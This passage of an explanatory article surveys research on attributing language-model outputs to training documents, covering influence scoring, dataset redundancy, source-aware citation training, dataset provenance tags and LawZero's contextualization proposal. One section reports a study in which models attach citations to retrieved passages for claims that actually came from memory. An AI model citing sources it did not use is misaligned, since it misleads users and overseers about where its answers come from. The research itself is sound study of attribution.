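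Li and colleagues asked each model five short questions per article, plainly and in four disguised forms. They then tried to trace the answers. Their main method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that converts an answer and a document into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity. Its inputs can include the language model's activations as well as text embeddings. In training, it learns to give the true source a higher score than other documents, including the anti-documents. The loss has the same form as the one for predicting tokens, with documents in place of the vocabulary:

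loss = −log [exp(score of true source) / sum of exp(score) over the true source and the wrong documents]

A second method, SteerFuse, needs no such training. It runs each document through the language model, averages the activations, and estimates whether pushing the model's internal state in the direction of that average would make the answer more likely. It then combines this estimate with an ordinary embedding search. The table shows the percentage of answers for which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

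| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the "best text search" in 41 of the 45 combinations, even though that label means whichever of eleven search methods did best for that model and form of question. But Li and colleagues trained it on answers whose sources they already knew, using 80 per cent of the articles for training and the rest for testing. A developer with an ordinary web collection has no such list of known sources. The collection would also be vastly larger than FakeWiki, and the drop in TRAK's score suggests how much size can matter.

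It is also unclear how much of SteerFuse's success comes from traces of training. It uses the model's activations while reading a candidate document, so a relevant document could score well even if the model had never trained on it. Li and colleagues also found that embedding search accounted for about 96 per cent of the benefit of combining the two signals. The activations helped most when the question's words had been replaced.

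Unlike a normal search test, FakeWiki guarantees that the models were trained on the correct sources, but it doesn't establish which source produced the answer. A method gets full credit for finding a paraphrase even if the model learned the fact from the original article, and nobody retrained the models without either document. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high-ranking document as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim", and recommend that a person inspect the results.

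### When removing one copy changes nothing

These searches may seem pointless if no single document caused the answer. As the opening section showed, a model can still answer 1931 when either the newspaper report or the blog post about the bridge is missing from its training data. A recent study of image generators suggests that this is normal in large datasets.

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing random noise. To avoid retraining a model for every picture they wanted to test, they built each generator from many separately trained parts and averaged the parts' outputs. They trained a different combination of parts on each picture. Switching off every part trained on a given picture removed that picture's influence completely, but left at least one part trained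 on each of the other pictures. They could then generate images from the same noise with and without those parts and compare the two.

For each generated image, they measured the largest change that any single removal from the training data could cause. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures, this change shrank steadily as the training set grew. The same happened when they removed all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. Removing the artist behind the most similar painting gave a clearly different image when the training data contained 1,336 artworks (the artist was Robert Campin in their example), but left the image almost unchanged when it contained 50,000.

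Dai and Gifford checked whether the unusual design caused the effect, since averaging many parts could dilute any one picture's influence. They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one picture at a time, and found the same decline as the set grew from 256 to 1,024 pictures. They also kept the share of data they removed constant, so the effect isn't due only to removing a smaller fraction of a larger set.

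They conjecture that large datasets contain the same useful features many times over, so the rest of the data can replace whatever is missing. In a commentary for Kaptur, a website on visual technology, Paul Melcher writes that deleting one file of a famous painting doesn't delete the painting, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions.

If the conjecture is right, text should behave similarly, because the redundancy comes from the data, not the type of model. Short factual answers may be even harder to attribute than images, because an answer such as "1931" can't change by a tiny amount the way an image can. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, where small changes also disappear, Dai and Gifford found that 14 of 3,731 images stayed identical whichever picture they removed.

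However, the rate of decline doesn't carry over to text collections. It varied even between two sets of small greyscale images, and text collections mix facts that appear in thousands of documents with facts that appear in one. A date that only one parish newsletter mentions may have a clear causal source no matter how large the collection is. Even image generators trained on about a billion pictures occasionally produce near-copies of a training picture.

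Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects attribution methods in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts, such as that an invented function always returns the same value, and varied the number of differently worded documents (N) that taught each fact. A method's score was the share of those N documents that appeared in its top N results. As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions lowered TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

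Repetition need not make the documents impossible to find, though. Yu and colleagues discovered that the useful evidence sat in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the whole document buried it. Saturation made this worse by shrinking the gradients of exactly those tokens that the model had learned best. They replaced the usual loss, −log p, with −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients are related by:

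gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of new loss

The new loss therefore removes the factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident. In the two-weight model, the scores of A and B would each stay at +2 however confident the model became, instead of falling to 0.0002. Yu and colleagues also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On one artificial dataset, with 50 documents per fact and misleading extras, the two changes together raised the simplest gradient method's score from 0.01 to 1.00. Changing the loss also improved three methods on the real facts from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, this time judged by retraining.

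So the objection is right about single documents but doesn't rule out tracing an answer to a group of them. A developer could use text search and influence scores to collect the newspaper report, the blog post and any other copies, then remove them all and retrain. If the answer changes, the group was a cause, even though no single member was necessary. Dai and Gifford say their results leave this kind of attribution open. They also suggest that removing duplicates before training might make single sources easier to identify, although a deduplication program might not recognise the blog post as a copy of the report.

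Melcher goes further and argues that a trained model contains no information about which pictures produced an output, so any record must come from before training. That is too strong if tracing an output to a group of pictures counts, but he has a point about payment. Removing the newspaper's report and the blogger's post together can show that they jointly caused an answer, but not that the blogger copied the report, which matters for dividing the money.

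### Cost and access

Verbatim matching needs fairly little computing power once the index exists. OLMoTrace runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of fast disks and no graphics chips. TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 alone take up 87 terabytes, and producing them requires running the model over every passage. OLMo's training data has nearly nine times as many documents, so the same method would need about 750 terabytes even if each document took no more space than a C4 passage. The gradients also apply to only one version of the weights, so a developer who trains a new model has to compute them again, whereas the text index can be reused as long as the data stays the same.

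All three methods need the training data, and influence functions also need the weights. This means that mostly only developers can use them, except on the few models, such as OLMo, whose developers publish everything. Someone who uses a closed model can search the public web for a supporting source, but the search won't show whether the model trained on it. Even a developer with full access has to run a new search for each answer. This is one reason to use systems such as DebugLM, which train the model itself to report a label.

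## Training a model to cite the documents it learned from

If a developer attaches a name to every training document, the model can learn to give the right name after its answer. An answer about the Velm bridge might then end with the title of the newspaper report, without anyone having to search the training data for it. This is internal citation, in which the model names a training document from its weights, without retrieval. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage recipe for it, called source-aware training.

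### The two stages

The first stage is continual pretraining, in which the developer takes a trained model and continues next-token training on a new body of documents. Each document contains a unique document identifier, such as a code or a title, and the training maximises:

Σ_i log p_θ(text of document i, including its identifier)

The model learns to predict the identifier as it does any other text, using the ordinary training objective. What the model learns about the identifier depends on where the developer puts it in the training text.

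| Placement | Order of the training text | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sentence 1, sentence 2, sentence 3 | Predicting the text |
| Beginning | Identifier, sentence 1, sentence 2, sentence 3 | Predicting the text from the identifier |
| End | Sentence 1, sentence 2, sentence 3, identifier | Predicting the identifier from the whole document |
| Repeated | Sentence 1, identifier, sentence 2, identifier, sentence 3, identifier | Predicting the identifier after every sentence |

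As described earlier, joining several documents into one sequence leads the model to link a name with the wrong text. This severely hurt citation in early experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, so they also disabled attention between documents. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens.

After the first stage, the model may have linked facts to identifiers, but it has had no practice at citing when it answers a question. The second stage is instruction tuning on examples that each contain a question, an answer and the identifier of a document that supports the answer. It maximises:

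Σ_i [log p_θ(answer_i | question_i) + log p_θ(identifier_i | question_i, answer_i)]

In the second term the answer is already on the page, and the model has to find an identifier that fits it.

Writing such examples for every document in a pretraining collection would be expensive, so Khalifa and colleagues took them from only half of the documents. They then tested whether the model could cite the other half, which appeared only in the first stage of training. All the results below are for that other half.

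### A test on invented biographies

For the test, the researchers built BioCite, a collection of 100,000 short documents that each mix facts about two to four invented people. One document covers where Marleigh Austin studied, when Isaiah Brown was born and where Lora Johnston works, among other things. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", joins the first three letters of each person's surname, with the surnames in random order. Each fact appears in only one document, but the model was trained on three versions of every document, each with the sentences in a different order.

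The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. When it cited a document, a program allowed only tokens that, at each step, continued an identifier on a list of those in the training data. *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval* (2026) uses the same technique in a search system, keeping the ten most probable partial identifiers at each step and adding identifiers to the list as new documents arrive.

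The model was poor at citing documents from the second half when the identifier appeared only at the beginning or only at the end of each document. An identifier at the beginning trains the model to go from identifier to text, and the reversal curse would lead us to expect that this doesn't teach it to go from text to identifier, as citing requires. An identifier at the end trains the right direction, but the model learns to predict it from the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact.

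Repeating the identifier worked much better. When the model answered correctly, it ranked the right identifier first 47.3 per cent of the time (Hits@1). However, the repetition added about 80 per cent more training tokens and hurt the model's predictions of ordinary text more than any other placement.

Another method was to put the identifier once at the end of the document, instead of repeating it, and train the model to recite some of the document before giving the identifier. When asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model answers Harvard, continues with the document's next sentence, about someone else's career, and then gives the identifier. This recreates some of the text that came before the identifier in training. The method also worked for the second half and did less damage than repetition, but it makes every answer longer.

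Showing the model each document with its sentences in several orders improved its citations considerably, while copying the facts into other documents improved only its answers. One likely reason is that when a document repeats its identifier, the model can copy the later ones from the first, so it has to work out the identifier only after the opening sentence. Shuffling puts other sentences first. The result for copied facts is discouraging for web text, where a fact often appears in many documents but seldom in several versions of one document.

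#### Could the model guess from surnames?

A question about Lora Johnston contains her surname, and the identifier contains part of it. BioCite has 557 surnames, so the surname alone would narrow the 100,000 documents to around 500. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the model relied on surnames by comparing questions about different people with the same surname. The model's ten best identifiers for the two questions overlapped by only 8 per cent on average, so it wasn't choosing by surname alone, but it could still have used the surname to rule out most documents. In one of their examples, the top three identifiers for a question about Alissa West all start with "wes".

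The better evidence comes from a run in which the researchers replaced the surnames with random eight-digit numbers, which contain no clue. Hits@1 fell only to 39.8 per cent. This drop overstates the loss, because Hits@1 covers only questions the model answered correctly, and the model answered more questions correctly with random numbers (95.9 per cent, against 88.8 with surnames). It gave both the right answer and the right document for about 38 per cent of all questions with random numbers and 42 per cent with surnames.

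### Real documents and paraphrased facts

BioCite's sentences all follow a few templates, so a question about a fact uses nearly the same words as the document that states it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on about 390 million tokens of more realistic text, drawn from Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of fictional documents the models could not have seen before. They presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, and the figures here come from the paper's latest revision.

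The researchers used document titles as identifiers and had a language model write new ones where titles were missing or duplicated. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model trained on scientific papers with their titles picked the right title for a paper 53.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 2.0 per cent when the identifiers were number codes that grouped the papers by subject.

The first method, Passive Indexing, adds the title to the end of each 768-token piece of a document. On questions about both the scientific papers and the fictional documents, only 2.4 per cent of the citations from Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, were correct. Repeating the title after every fact, which had worked in BioCite, barely helped. Training had taught the model to give the title after the document's own wording, but the questions often paraphrased that wording or combined several parts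 of the text.

Active Indexing adds synthetic questions and answers that restate the facts in many forms. It trains the link in both directions:

- **Source to fact.** A language model picks out up to ten important names or ideas in a document and writes questions that mention the title, such as "According to *New Bridge Opens at Velm*, when did the bridge open?"
- **Fact to source.** A language model takes passages from two to four related documents and writes a question that needs more than one of them, with an answer that gives a title after each statement. This makes the model practise producing the title after a paraphrase.

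The table shows citation precision, the percentage of the model's citations that were correct. For the two sets with short answers (the papers and the fictional documents), a citation had to match the one document that the question came from. For the other two sets, another model judged whether the cited document supported the statement.

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers (SciQAG) | Fictional documents (RepliQA) |
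|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| With Passive Indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| With source to fact only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| With fact to source only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| With both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown three examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

Most of the gain comes from training the model to go from a fact to its source, which is what a question about sources requires. Llama-3.1-8B did better still on the fictional documents, but only 36.2 per cent of its citations there matched the intended document. The matching rule is slightly harsh, because in a check on one of the best Qwen models, 7 per cent of the examples cited a different document that did support the answer.

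Extra text explains only part of the improvement. On RepliQA, Huang and colleagues found that repeating the titled documents brought no benefit. Adding paraphrases that gave no practice in using titles helped, but less than Active Indexing, whose results were still improving when the synthetic text reached 16 times the length of the original documents.

### Why an answer is harder to trace than a document

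Huang and colleagues also gave their models different amounts of text from RepliQA and asked for the title of the document it came from. The table shows how often their first choice was right.

| What the model had in front of it | Passive Indexing | Passive Indexing, more repetition | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
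| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

A whole document is easy to recognise partly because it contains so many clues. Picking one of RepliQA's 7,182 documents takes about 13 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The average document has 1,236 tokens, so each token needs to supply only about a hundredth of a bit. If a question and answer total 30 tokens, each token must supply over 0.4 bits. The whole document also repeats text the model has trained on, whereas the question and answer may use quite different words.

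Citing a source for the model's own answer is harder still, because the answer may be wrong. If the model answers that the Velm bridge opened in 1913, that answer points to the forum post or to no document at all. The last two rows differ only in the answer, so wrong or vague answers must account for the drop from 66.4 to 54.2 per cent.

With Passive Indexing, extra repetition nearly tripled the score on whole documents but slightly lowered the score on the model's own answers. A developer who tested only whether the model could name its training documents would have thought the repetition had worked.

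### Guessing from the title

A correct Wikipedia title is weak evidence that a model remembers what the article contains. Wikipedia's titles appear many times in the ordinary pretraining data of large models, and they are easy to guess because most are simply the name of the subject. Without any indexing, Qwen-2.5-7B got 20.0 per cent of its Wikipedia citations right. A Llama model with a billion weights, also without indexing, answered 34.7 per cent of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly but named the right article for 59.6 per cent.

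GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation: it scored 23.0 per cent on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers. But these results are a poor guide to what large models can do. Huang and colleagues restricted their own models to the list of titles, which was not possible with GPT-4.1, and a language model had invented many of the web pages' titles for the benchmark. GPT-4.1 also answered far better than the indexed Qwen model on the scientific papers, scoring 93.0 against 66.6, so it had clearly learned much of the subject.

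Other tests show that some large models can name the papers behind a finding. In *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, researchers gave 19 models the details of 68 published findings and asked them to name the papers without a search tool. On average, the closed models gave the correct title, author and journal for 22.7 per cent of the findings, and the open models did so for 0.6 per cent. Individual models were not consistently more accurate on the findings whose papers they could name.

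Active Indexing could also depend on the model guessing titles, so Huang and colleagues measured how guessable they were. A program ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to each RepliQA question and answer. The right title ranked 208th on average, and at least one wrong title ranked above it in over 90 per cent of cases. They then divided the questions into four groups by how easy the right title was to guess. Citation precision was 55.9 per cent in the easiest group and 40.0 per cent in the hardest.

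So the model must have learned to do more than pick the title that sounds closest. But the titles may have helped somewhat even in the hardest group, where the right title ranked 761st on average. That is still in the top ninth of the list, so the title gave some indication of the subject.

The mistakes also show that titles influence which documents a model cites. When asked how Boston was closing its digital divide, one model cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*, which doesn't contain the answer, instead of the correct document, which was about Boston's infrastructure plans. Another answer gave the correct date of a basketball game in Copenhagen but cited the Wikipedia article *Copenhagen*, which doesn't mention the game.

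### What the training costs

The two directions of Active Indexing together added 2.75 billion synthetic tokens, about seven times the original text. Continual pretraining of the 7-billion-weight model took 320 hours of computing on H200 graphics chips, compared with 43 for Passive Indexing, and a language model also had to write the synthetic text. Adding synthetic text at the same ratio to Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens would require about 42 trillion more. To avoid this, Khalifa and colleagues suggest making only selected, reliable sources citable.

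In return, the trained model needs almost no extra computation to cite a document. Huang and colleagues estimate that a retrieval system feeds the model about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

The training weakened some of the model's other abilities. Training on RepliQA alone, without titles, raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) from 6.7 to 32.2. Perplexity rose to 54.3 with Passive Indexing, but only to 26.5 with Active Indexing. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56 to around 50 per cent in every version. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training on a narrow collection, and varied synthetic text may reduce it.

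Synthetic text can also attribute errors to a real source. One of the published training examples, which cites the Wikipedia article on the film director Jack Arnold, says the television series Alias Smith and Jones aired in the 1950s, though it began in 1971. A model trained on many examples like this could learn false statements and then cite real documents for them. The quality of the model that writes the text also matters. In one test, citation precision was 30.6 per cent with synthetic text from GPT-4.1-mini and 25.3 per cent with text from a small model trained to imitate it.

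### Citing from the weights or from a search

The usual alternative is external citation, in which the model cites retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues compared the two on RepliQA with good and poor search results. The good results came from an embedding search, and four-fifths of the poor ones came from a BM25 keyword search, which did badly on this collection. They also trained a combined model that could use the retrieved documents and its weights. A fallback system tried external citation first and turned to the combined model only if the retrieved documents seemed inadequate. The table shows how often each approach gave the right answer.

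| Search results | Internal only | External only | Combined model | Fallback system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 31.9% | 62.2% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Poor | 31.9% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 32.9% |

Internal citation added very little when the search program was good. Only internal citation was right on 8.3 per cent of all the questions, and the fallback system recovered hardly any of these. Only external citation was right on 38.6 per cent. The case for internal citation is stronger when the search is poor or unavailable.

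A small study of Ontario's tenancy law also found that retrieval produced better citations than training alone. In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on questions paired with the section of the law that answers them. They scored its citations from 0 to 1, with half marks for the right section but the wrong subsection. The fine-tuned model scored 0.148 from its weights alone. The original model scored 0.44 with a search program, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.481 with one. The last two scores are effectively equal, since the test had only 27 questions and the difference amounts to about one question. The gap between training alone and retrieval is much larger. The fine-tuning did not include Active Indexing, which might have done better.

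*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion weights to use a scholarly search tool instead of its memory. Given a passage from a paper, the model looks for the work the passage cites. The system returns only papers in its records, so it cannot invent a reference. The tests include papers the model has not seen before, which internal citation can't reach until the developer trains the model on them. But the search tool only finds a paper that fits the passage, which doesn't show what the model learned from.

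### Does the cited document cause the answer?

Restricting citations to known titles guarantees that the document exists and that the developer trained on it. Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that Active Indexing ties each fact to its title so closely that a citation is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the answer came from it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* treats whether the model trained on a document, whether the document supports the answer, and whether it contributed to the answer as separate questions. Tests of internal citation have so far measured support.

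BioCite can't separate support from cause because each of its facts is about an invented person and appears in only one document, so the document that states a fact is also the only one that could have taught it. In the bridge example, by contrast, a model that cited the newspaper report would be right about support even if it had learned the date from the blog post.

Huang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the causal claim. On the scientific papers, Qwen-2.5-7B's answer accuracy was 65.9 before it trained on them and 66.6 after Active Indexing, while its citation precision rose from 0.6 to 32.6 per cent. The model seems to have learned mainly to attach titles to answers it could already give. Individual answers may have changed even though the average hardly did, and some of the papers may have been in the model's original pretraining data. In that case, a paper could have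 caused an answer through pretraining rather than through the later training that taught the model its title.

The model could not have read the fictional documents before, but it still answered 24.2 per cent of the questions about them correctly without training on them, compared with 31.9 per cent with Active Indexing. Many of the right answers must therefore have been possible to work out from the question or from general knowledge, and the cited document may have made no difference to them.

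The title test described above gives similar evidence. The model named the right document 66.4 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the correct answer, more often than when it used its own. It can evidently find a source for an answer it did not produce. If a user tells it that the bridge opened in 1931, it might repeat the date and cite the newspaper report, even though the date came from the user.

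Models can also cite retrieved documents they did not use. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a value in every retrieved passage that contained it. If a model still gave the original value, that claim must have come from its weights. The four models with at least 3 billion weights added citations to 89 to 100 per cent of these claims from memory, even though the cited passages gave a different value. They cited passages at about the same rate, 93 to 98 per cent, for claims that did come from the passages. The experiment found only 35 to 70 claims from memory per model, and it tested citations of retrieved documents rather than training documents. But it shows that a model can learn where citations belong without learning to base them on the sources it used.

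### An experiment that would test it

No published study of internal citation seems to include a removal test, in which researchers retrain the model without the cited document and check whether the answer changes. The FakeWiki collection that Li and colleagues built would suit this test well, because it already includes paraphrases and misleading versions of its fictional articles. The test needs cases in which the document that supports an answer is not the one that caused the model to give it, and the bridge example suggests three.

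| What the model trains on | If researchers remove the titled report | What a causal citation would be |
|---|---|---|
| A titled report that is the only source of the date | The model should lose the date | The report |
| Untitled text that teaches the date first, then the titled report | The model should keep the date | None |
| The titled report and a misleading version with its own title | The model should lose the date | The report, never the misleading version |

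The second case is the most informative. If the model cites the titled report there as often as in the first case, it is citing documents that support its claim, whether or not it learned the claim from them. The model would also need a way to cite nothing, because a program that makes it choose from a list of titles forces it to name a document even when none was responsible. Zhou and colleagues let their models write "none".

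Retraining once for every document would cost too much, but the researchers could remove many documents at a time. They would first train a model on the whole collection and record its answers and citations. They would then train 20 more models from the same starting point, each without a random half of the documents, so that each document would be missing from about ten of them. For any document, they could then calculate:

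effect = average log p(original answer | question) in models trained with the document − the same average in models trained without it

If internal citations are causal, the documents the model cites should have much larger effects than uncited documents on the same subject. The design also covers copies, because about five of the 20 models would lack both the newspaper report and the blog post. The researchers could therefore see whether removing both changes an answer that stays the same when only one is removed.

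Removing a document must also remove everything made from it, including the synthetic questions that mention its title and those that combine it with other documents. Otherwise the date would stay in the training data after the report was removed. At the training speed Huang and colleagues report, 20 such runs on a collection the size of RepliQA, with 16 times as much synthetic text, would take roughly 160 hours on H200 chips, about half the computing time of their longest run.

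The researchers could also check whether the cited document is enough by itself to support the answer. *SelfCite*, by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, rewards a model for citing sentences in its context when deleting them makes its answer less likely and when keeping only those sentences preserves the answer. This improved the model's citations by up to 5.3 points on a standard test. For training documents, the researchers could look at the models whose training data included the newspaper report but none of the other sources for the date.

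The second stage currently rewards the model for naming a document that supports the answer. Developers could also use the results to reward it instead for naming the document whose removal changed the answer, or for citing nothing if no removal changed it. Zhou and colleagues' training on user suggestions worked in much the same way, but each label required only a few extra answers from the model. Here the labels would require retraining, and developers would have to repeat at least some of that retraining for each new model.

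## Labelling the kind of source during training

Teaching a model to name the document behind each fact takes a great deal of extra training text. A developer could instead label each text only with the kind of source it came from, such as a newspaper, a forum or a collection of medical questions. Readers couldn't use this label to find the page to check, but it might help them decide how far to trust an answer, or help the developer identify which dataset to fix.

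### A hint before the text

The simplest method is metadata conditioning, in which each training document starts with a hint about its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, described earlier, the hint is the document's web domain. Pages about Apple's chief executive Tim Cook range from biographies to jokes that he doesn't cook, and the domain helps the model predict which kind follows. The researchers removed the domains for the last tenth of training so the model would also work without them.

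This made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests. Standard training averaged 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but they found a gain at four model sizes and with three collections of web text.

The model also learned to answer differently depending on which site's address came before a question. It got 60.9 per cent of a set of common-sense questions right with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 per cent with no address, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses can also work if they sound like the right sort of site.

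None of this gives the user a citation, because the training never makes the model predict the domain. The benefit seems to come from grouping similar documents together, and may not depend on identifying their source. When the researchers replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7, and short topic labels written by another model did almost as well (56.6).

Conditioning can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short piece of it, though they did better on tasks with longer prompts. Users' questions are often short and have no label. The final training stage, which leaves out domains, deals with a related problem, since the 1.6-billion-weight model averaged only 50.3 without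 it.

### Tags that name a dataset

A provenance tag is a label that the model learns to produce itself. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, describe a way to train a model to name the dataset behind a response, so that developers can find out where it picked up a bad habit. The method, DebugLM, works on datasets of questions and answers:

1. The developer gives each dataset its own tag, which is a single new token in the model's vocabulary.
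2. The model trains on each example in two versions. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer.
3. To read out a tag, the developer puts the marker before a new question. The model answers and then adds a tag. Without the marker, it only answers.
4. A third version of the examples teaches refusal. It has the marker and some dataset's tag before the question. If the tag belongs to the example's own dataset, the model learns to give a standard refusal. If it belongs to another dataset, the model learns to answer as usual.

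The first two versions of an example give this loss:

loss = −log p(answer | question) − β log p(answer, tag | marker, question)

β sets the weight of the tagged version. Because the tag comes last, the model is trained to predict the source from the answer, which metadata conditioning does not train it to do.

Suppose a developer turns articles about the Velm bridge into questions and answers, and the date 1931 appears with the same wording in three examples tagged "newspapers" and one tagged "blogs". The loss is lowest when the model gives "newspapers" a probability of 75 per cent and "blogs" 25 per cent. These probabilities fairly summarise where the answer appears in the training data, but they would be the same if the model had learned the date from the blog example and had little left to learn from the others. DebugLM therefore trains the model to report which datasets support an answer,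 but the loss doesn't train it to report which source it learned the answer from.

#### How accurate the tags were

Mo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on four datasets by instruction tuning, then on a fifth by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy. They tested the models on questions held back from training. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the right tag, alongside results for two outside methods. One compares wording, and the other uses a separate small model trained to sort responses by dataset.

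| Dataset | Training stage | DebugLM | Shared wording | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (invented authors) | First | 98.6% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| ChatDoctor (medical questions) | First | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | First | 98.6% | 95.5% | 98.9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | First | 84.8% | 81.1% | 92.1% |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | Second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
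| Average | | 95.9% | 94.4% | 98.0% |

Qwen-3-8B averaged 95.7 per cent. The tags from the first stage persisted through the second, which matters because most developers train in several stages. The perfect score for the second stage is much less informative, because that stage had only one dataset, whose multiple-choice questions look different from the other data.

The larger difficulty is that these datasets are easy to tell apart. A program that only compared wording did nearly as well as DebugLM, and the separate classifier, which has no access to the larger model's weights, did better. A model could score well by classifying a question as medical. Even if it had learned the answer in its original pretraining, which has no tag in these experiments, the ChatDoctor tag would still count as correct.

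Mo and colleagues argue that the model has learned more than the surface features of each dataset. When they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, DebugLM stayed accurate while the accuracy of the outside methods fell sharply. However, those methods seem to have had only a single answer letter to match, while DebugLM also had the question. The models also gave the right tag for every question in a newly written set about TOFU's invented authors, but the published example includes the author's name, which appears in no other dataset. A harder test used a separate tag for each of 199 authors and 14 kinds of harmful request, and DebugLM again did better than the outside methods. Tags this specific are close to the document identifiers described in the previous section.

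In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on questions that each came from one tagged source, then asked questions that needed two. They counted a success if both sources' tags appeared among ten responses to a question. Llama-3-8B succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time and Qwen-3-8B 99.8 per cent. But the models got only 30 and 21 per cent of the answers right, respectively, so they must often have named the right sources for a wrong answer. The scoring also ignored any wrong tags among the ten responses. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could read all the likely tags from a single response, without sampling ten.

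#### Refusal and cost

In tests of the refusal feature, putting a dataset's tag in front made the models refuse nearly all questions from that dataset and hardly any from the others. This method takes much less computation than retraining, but the dataset's effect on the weights remains. It also depends on the datasets being distinct. If the Velm question appears in both the newspaper and forum datasets and the developer blocks the forum tag, the model has been trained to refuse the question when the example came from the forum and answer it when the example came from the newspaper, even though the question looks the same in both cases.

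Training on all three versions of every example roughly triples the amount of training text. Ordinary performance improved overall, with Llama-3-8B averaging 73.0 per cent on the five datasets' own tasks with DebugLM, compared with 60.8 per cent without tags. Its accuracy on the medical questions rose from 35 to 82 per cent. The tags seem unlikely to account for so large a gain, and the extra practice on the same examples may be a better explanation. The model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent.

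Nobody can apply this method to a model they can't train further. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with pretraining data, which contains millions of overlapping sources.

### Facts and reports of claims

A more ambitious proposal would change the form of the training data itself. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system called Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a process they call contextualization would put every record into one of two forms:

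- **A factual statement** gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or something proven.
- **A communication act** records that someone said or wrote something, along with who, where and when.

Almost everything on the web would take the second form. One of the paper's examples records that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false. Text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", can also be recorded this way, because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

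The Velm documents would look something like this, with invented dates:

| Document | Record in the training data | Statement the model has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper report | The Velm Gazette reported in 1956 that the bridge opened in 1931 | The bridge opened in 1931 |
| B, blog post | A local blogger wrote in 2011 that the bridge opened in 1931 | The bridge opened in 1931 |
| C, forum post | A forum user wrote in 2014 that the bridge opened in 1913 | The bridge opened in 1913 |

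The statements in the last column are in the factual form, but the training data doesn't say whether they are true. They are latent variables, things the model never observes and has to infer. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record. Whenever the record is a claim, the truth of the claim must be one of them. For the newspaper report, the calculation is:

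p(Gazette reports 1931) = p(opened in 1931) × p(Gazette reports 1931 | opened in 1931) + p(did not) × p(Gazette reports 1931 | did not)

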